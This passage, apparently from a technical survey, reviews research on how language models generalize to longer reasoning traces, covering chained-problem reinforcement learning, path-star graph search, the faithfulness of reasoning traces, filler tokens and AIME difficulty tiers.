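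Ordinary pretraining may also help models generalize to longer instances. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters, from different points in its pretraining and trained each one on short additions and mazes. Versions with more pretraining generalized to longer instances, although before this training the model could barely do the addition task and had never been trained on the maze symbols.

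### Reinforcement learning on chained problems

Reinforcement learning can lengthen traces without showing the model any correct steps, because it rewards the final answer. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made long problems by linking GSM8K problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, a wallet costs ten times that amount, and the money still needed for the wallet sets the number of pages in a letter. A program can compute the final answer from the original problems, so nobody has to label the chain.

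Before this training, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.7% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. Carrying results from one problem to the next was evidently a separate difficulty, although the substituted numbers may also have made some problems harder.

Motwani and colleagues trained the model on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, and training on chains of up to four raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.2%. Training on chains of five then added less than a point. The model's range extended beyond the training length, but only by one problem at a time and with low accuracy.

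The order of training mattered. Training only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on a random mixture did not improve accuracy on the longer chains. At the start, only about one attempt in 28 at a chain of five was correct, so the model got very little reward to learn from. Each earlier stage made success on the next length more common.

Shin and colleagues trained a small transformer on chains of one or two string operations and then used reinforcement learning on chains of five. The model never produced a correct answer on the longer chains, so it never received a reward. After a short round of training on joined labels, only 77% of which were correct, reinforcement learning improved the model steadily. The imperfect labels were useful because they only had to make some correct attempts likely, which reinforcement learning could then reward.

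### Token limits during training

Reinforcement learning usually limits how much a model may write. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) defines *extrapolation* as performing better when the test allows more tokens than training did. A training limit that seems generous for the training problems can still affect performance on harder ones. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained models on mathematics with different limits, up to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on problems like those in training stopped improving once the limit reached 256 tokens, but accuracy on problems from a different distribution kept rising with the limit. The pattern was the same when every model could write up to 4,096 tokens in the test, so the higher limits had changed what the models learned.

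Training on hard problems with too low a token limit can suppress the long traces needed to solve them, as happened in *e3* (2025) with a limit of 8,000 tokens. A likely reason is that a trace which reaches the limit before answering earns no reward, so training favours shorter ones. Raising the difficulty and the limit together worked better than raising either alone, and later raising the limit to 16,000 tokens brought further gains on medium and hard problems.

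These studies measure trace length in tokens, not steps. A longer trace in mathematics may contain several attempts at the same problem or a check of an earlier result, so gains from longer traces do not prove that a model can repeat one step more times.

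## When writing steps does not make the problem easier

Condition 1 requires breaking the problem into steps, which helps only if each step is easier than the whole problem. A trace can have many steps with nearly all the difficulty in one of them.

### One hard step among many easy ones

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task with this property. In a *path-star graph*, several arms of equal length lead away from a start node. The model receives the arrows in random order, the start node and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path between them. Here is an instance with two arms:

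k→b, s→a, f→h, d→k, s→d, a→f. What is the path from s to b?

The answer is s, d, k, b:

| Path so far | Next node | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| s | d | Trace the path back from b to k to d |
| s, d | k | Look up the arrow from d |
| s, d, k | b | Look up the arrow from k |

Only the first choice is difficult, and the model must make it in a single pass, before writing any of the path.

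Ordinary training makes this worse because a language model learns to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens instead of its own guesses, a method called *teacher forcing*. The model therefore learns to predict k with a single lookup from d, which is already in its input. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to search backwards only by training on the first node. Partial progress on that search doesn't improve the prediction, as in tasks with a high globality degree, because one wrong link makes the result arbitrary.

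After training on 200,000 graphs, several networks, including a pretrained GPT-2, fit the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same size with d arms, they found the right path only about one time in d, no better than guessing. When given a random first node, most networks followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

Models did far better when they learned to write the path backwards, as b, k, d, s. Only one arrow leads into each node, so each backward step is a single lookup. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reversed the digits of a sum.

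Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps of this search a model can do in one pass. They asked only for the first node and allowed no written reasoning. A small transformer trained from scratch learned searches of up to three steps, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o learned searches of five steps. GPT-5.4, with worked examples in the prompt, did better than guessing on searches of seven steps. In contrast, models trained to write out the backward search solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

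### Teaching the hard step with easier versions

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that next-token training is poorly suited to tasks that require planning ahead. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, challenges this by changing the supervision. With ordinary training on 100 million examples, small transformers never learned the task, even on graphs of nine nodes. Several changes made small graphs learnable:

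- hiding or replacing some nodes of the correct path in the model's input
- naming a random node on the arm as the target, instead of always the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees and testing on plain arms
- making the model rank all the later nodes of the path at every step

Each change gives the model easier versions of the hard step. If the target in the example is k instead of b, the model finds d by going back one arrow instead of two. Several changes leave the Clever Hans cheat available, so Frydenlund concludes that the lack of easier versions, not just the cheat, made the task unlearnable. The cycle task also became easier to learn when Abbe and colleagues mixed small cycles with large ones.

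The improvement fades quickly as graphs grow. These are the results for hiding random nodes of the path, where a run counts as successful if more than 95% of its answers are right:

| Arms | Nodes per arm, including the start | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 80% |
| 4 | 7 | 40% |
| 5 | 7 | 0% |
| 2 | 9 | 40% |
| 4 | 9 | 0% |

Frydenlund also tried several traces. One paired the first node of every arm with its last node, giving "a h, d b" for the example. The model could then find b in the list and read off d. But to write each pair, it had to follow a whole arm in one pass, and it learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. This trace moves the hard step without dividing it. In another format, models could list the nodes of the correct arm in any order, but they still did not discover the easy backward order.

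Predicting further ahead also helps. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next two tokens at once, though the models still wrote one token at a time when tested. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, these models were right 100% of the time, compared with 50% after ordinary training. In a simplified two-layer network, training on the extra token led the first layer to attend to the goal and the second to find the node before it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly perfect results on path-star graphs with a different change to the training objective.

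These methods teach a network to do the backward search inside one pass, so the number of layers still limits how far it can search. Writing out the search steps in the right order removes that limit, but someone has to know that order.

### Answers that ignore the trace

Even when a trace contains sensible steps, the model may not use them. Some models trained on PITA, for example, gave correct labels after invalid proofs. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by changing one step in a trace that had led to a correct answer, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. Suppose the trace for Roger's tennis balls contains 2 × 3 = 6, and the researchers change the 6 to 15. There are three main outcomes:

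| Outcome | Possible continuation |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Corrected | Wait, 2 × 3 is 6, so 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Propagated | 5 + 15 = 20 |

They ran the test on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For Gemma 2, a Google model, they collected 21,238 continuations on school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and a set of harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

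| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Ignored | Corrected | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often it followed the wrong step. A model that ignores an error can evidently get the right value without relying on the written one, whereas a model that propagates the error is computing from the written value, as the argument about repeated steps requires.

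The first comparison could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of the type of change, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in GSM8K and inserted misleading statements in the other two sets. They therefore ran the missing combinations. Misleading statements in GSM8K propagated only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in a hard arithmetic task propagated 64.5% of the time. Within MMLU, where the format and types of change were the same, propagation ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

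The distinction between "ignored" and "corrected" errors is unreliable. A language model classified the continuations, and rewording its instructions changed the share of ignored errors among the non-propagated cases from 4% to 89%. Propagation is easier to identify, but the figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. In a random sample, human annotators found 24% propagation on that benchmark, compared with 44% in the original labels. The annotators' figure was still higher than those for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

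Llama 3.1 showed the same trend, with propagation rising from 12.4% on GSM8K to 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning propagated far fewer errors, 16.8% at most, and its rates followed the order of difficulty less closely. Jia and Mu did not test models with 70 billion parameters or more, so the rates may differ for today's leading models.

Difficulty here is measured by the model's own accuracy, not the number of steps, so a single obscure fact can be harder than a long calculation. The test also starts only from problems the model had solved, and it changes one step at a time.

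### What a row of dots can compute

A more extreme test replaces the steps with meaningless *filler tokens*, such as dots. Wei and colleagues (2022) found no gain from dots, but Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (*Let's Think Dot by Dot*, 2024) found tasks on which small transformers could learn to use them.

In the main task, the model receives a list of number strings and must say whether the digits of any three strings add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. In the list 31, 24, 52, 27, the strings 31, 52 and 27 meet this condition, because 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 and 1 + 2 + 7 = 10. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, a four-layer transformer got 100% right with dots. Without dots it got 66%, which is close to guessing.

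The dots help because the network can work on them in parallel. At each dot, it can add one pair of strings in an early layer, then look for a third string that completes the sum in the next layer. It combines the results at the final token. More dots allow more parallel computation, but the number of layers still limits how many operations can happen in sequence. The network can use a result from an earlier dot only in a higher layer, so a long chain of results soon runs out of layers. A chain of written results does not have this limit. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens remains within TC0.

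Models also had difficulty learning to use the dots. They succeeded when all the pair sums were written out in half of the training examples. Models trained on dots alone reached about 71%, the same as models without dots. Traces in which each step depended on earlier results did not help in 8 of 9 runs.

Large models now benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on short systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. They could also read intermediate values from the model's internal numbers at the filler positions. When they copied these numbers from one problem into another, the model's answer changed in about 35% of cases, so the model was using them.

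With filler, the values appeared across successive layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately. With a written trace, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that computation over filler resembles a single pass spread over more positions, which fits the limit that Pfau and colleagues described. The gains show that an answer can improve without readable steps. But these equations needed only a few operations in sequence, so the gains give no reason to expect filler to replace a trace of hundreds of dependent steps.

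### Problems that need a different approach

Some problems are hard because the solver doesn't know which steps to take. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, sorted the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME into four tiers, based on how well models did on them. The table compares Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, a version of it trained on about 1,000 long reasoning traces (s1.1), and the much larger DeepSeek-R1:

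| Tier | Problems | Qwen2.5 | s1.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 71.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 10 | 13.8% | 91.3% | 98.8% |
| Hard | 12 | 1.0% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| Extremely hard | 4 | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |

The tiers are based on the models' own scores, which partly explains the steady decline. The reasons for failure are more informative. On the hard tier, errors accumulated over several steps. One geometry problem splits into four parts, which s1.1 got right 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. The product is 32.8%, close to its actual accuracy of 37.5% on the whole problem, although there were only eight attempts at each. More training traces helped, but accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even with a million traces. Models that used reinforcement learning or outside tools did somewhat better.

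More traces did not help on the extremely hard tier. Sun and colleagues found that models kept using familiar methods that suited these problems badly. In one problem, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue with equal probability, and the model must find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. DeepSeek-R1 kept trying to count the colourings for each rotation and correct for overlaps, which is very complicated for this problem.

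Sorting the colourings by the number of blue corners is easier. With five or more, no rotation works because there are too few red places for the blue corners. With three or fewer, some rotation always works, because each pair of blue corners rules out at most two of the seven rotations, and three pairs rule out at most six. All 93 of these colourings therefore work. Of the 70 colourings with four blue corners, 22 work, so the probability is (93 + 22)/256 = 115/256. Each step of this argument is easy once the solver has chosen it.

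DeepSeek-R1 could count the case of four blue corners when asked about it separately, but in the full problem it often skipped to a wrong answer after a long trace. So even in this tier, the missing idea was only one obstacle.

These scores date from early 2025 and are weak evidence about the limits of current models. AI systems have since answered research questions far harder than any contest problem. According to the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI has released a computer-checked proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, and Anthropic has proved VP ≠ VNP. Models can therefore now find unfamiliar approaches. But success alone doesn't show whether a model had a better first idea or tried and rejected more approaches.

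### Search as a repeated step

The second possibility is an objection to treating the need for new ideas as a separate kind of difficulty. A solver that doesn't know the right choice can try the options in turn, going back when one fails, and each of these moves can be an easy step. The model can solve the octagon problem without insight by checking all 256 colourings against all seven rotations, which takes at most 1,792 simple checks.

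The path-star graph also has such a solution. A depth-first search from s could write s, a, f, h, return to s, and then write d, k, b. At each step the model only has to follow an arrow to a new node, or go back when none is left, so it never has to identify the right arm in advance.

In theory, transformers of constant depth can carry out depth-first search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites an earlier proof of this and analyses how transformers learn to do it. In experiments for *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), three-layer transformers learned the steps of such a search on every graph size tested. But learning became harder as the graphs grew, and using larger models did not make it easier. One likely reason is that each step gets harder, since the model has to find unused arrows in a longer list and keep track of where it has been.

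The trace can also become very long. For a graph with 10 arms of 20 nodes each, the backward search visits 20 nodes. The forward search visits 110 on average and 200 at worst, not counting the moves back. If the path instead splits in two at each of 20 levels, there are about a million endpoints to try. A problem with 30 yes-or-no choices has about a billion combinations. Condition 1 still holds in these cases, but the number of steps grows so fast that even a tiny error rate or a generous token limit becomes a serious obstacle.

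A good idea shortens the search by ruling out many possibilities at once, as the argument about pairs of blue corners does. A model can also learn to try promising choices first. The step function then includes judging which choices are promising, and this may be its hardest part, as with choosing the first node of a path-star graph. If short training problems rarely require that judgement, practising on them will teach the model how to carry out a search but not which choices to try first.
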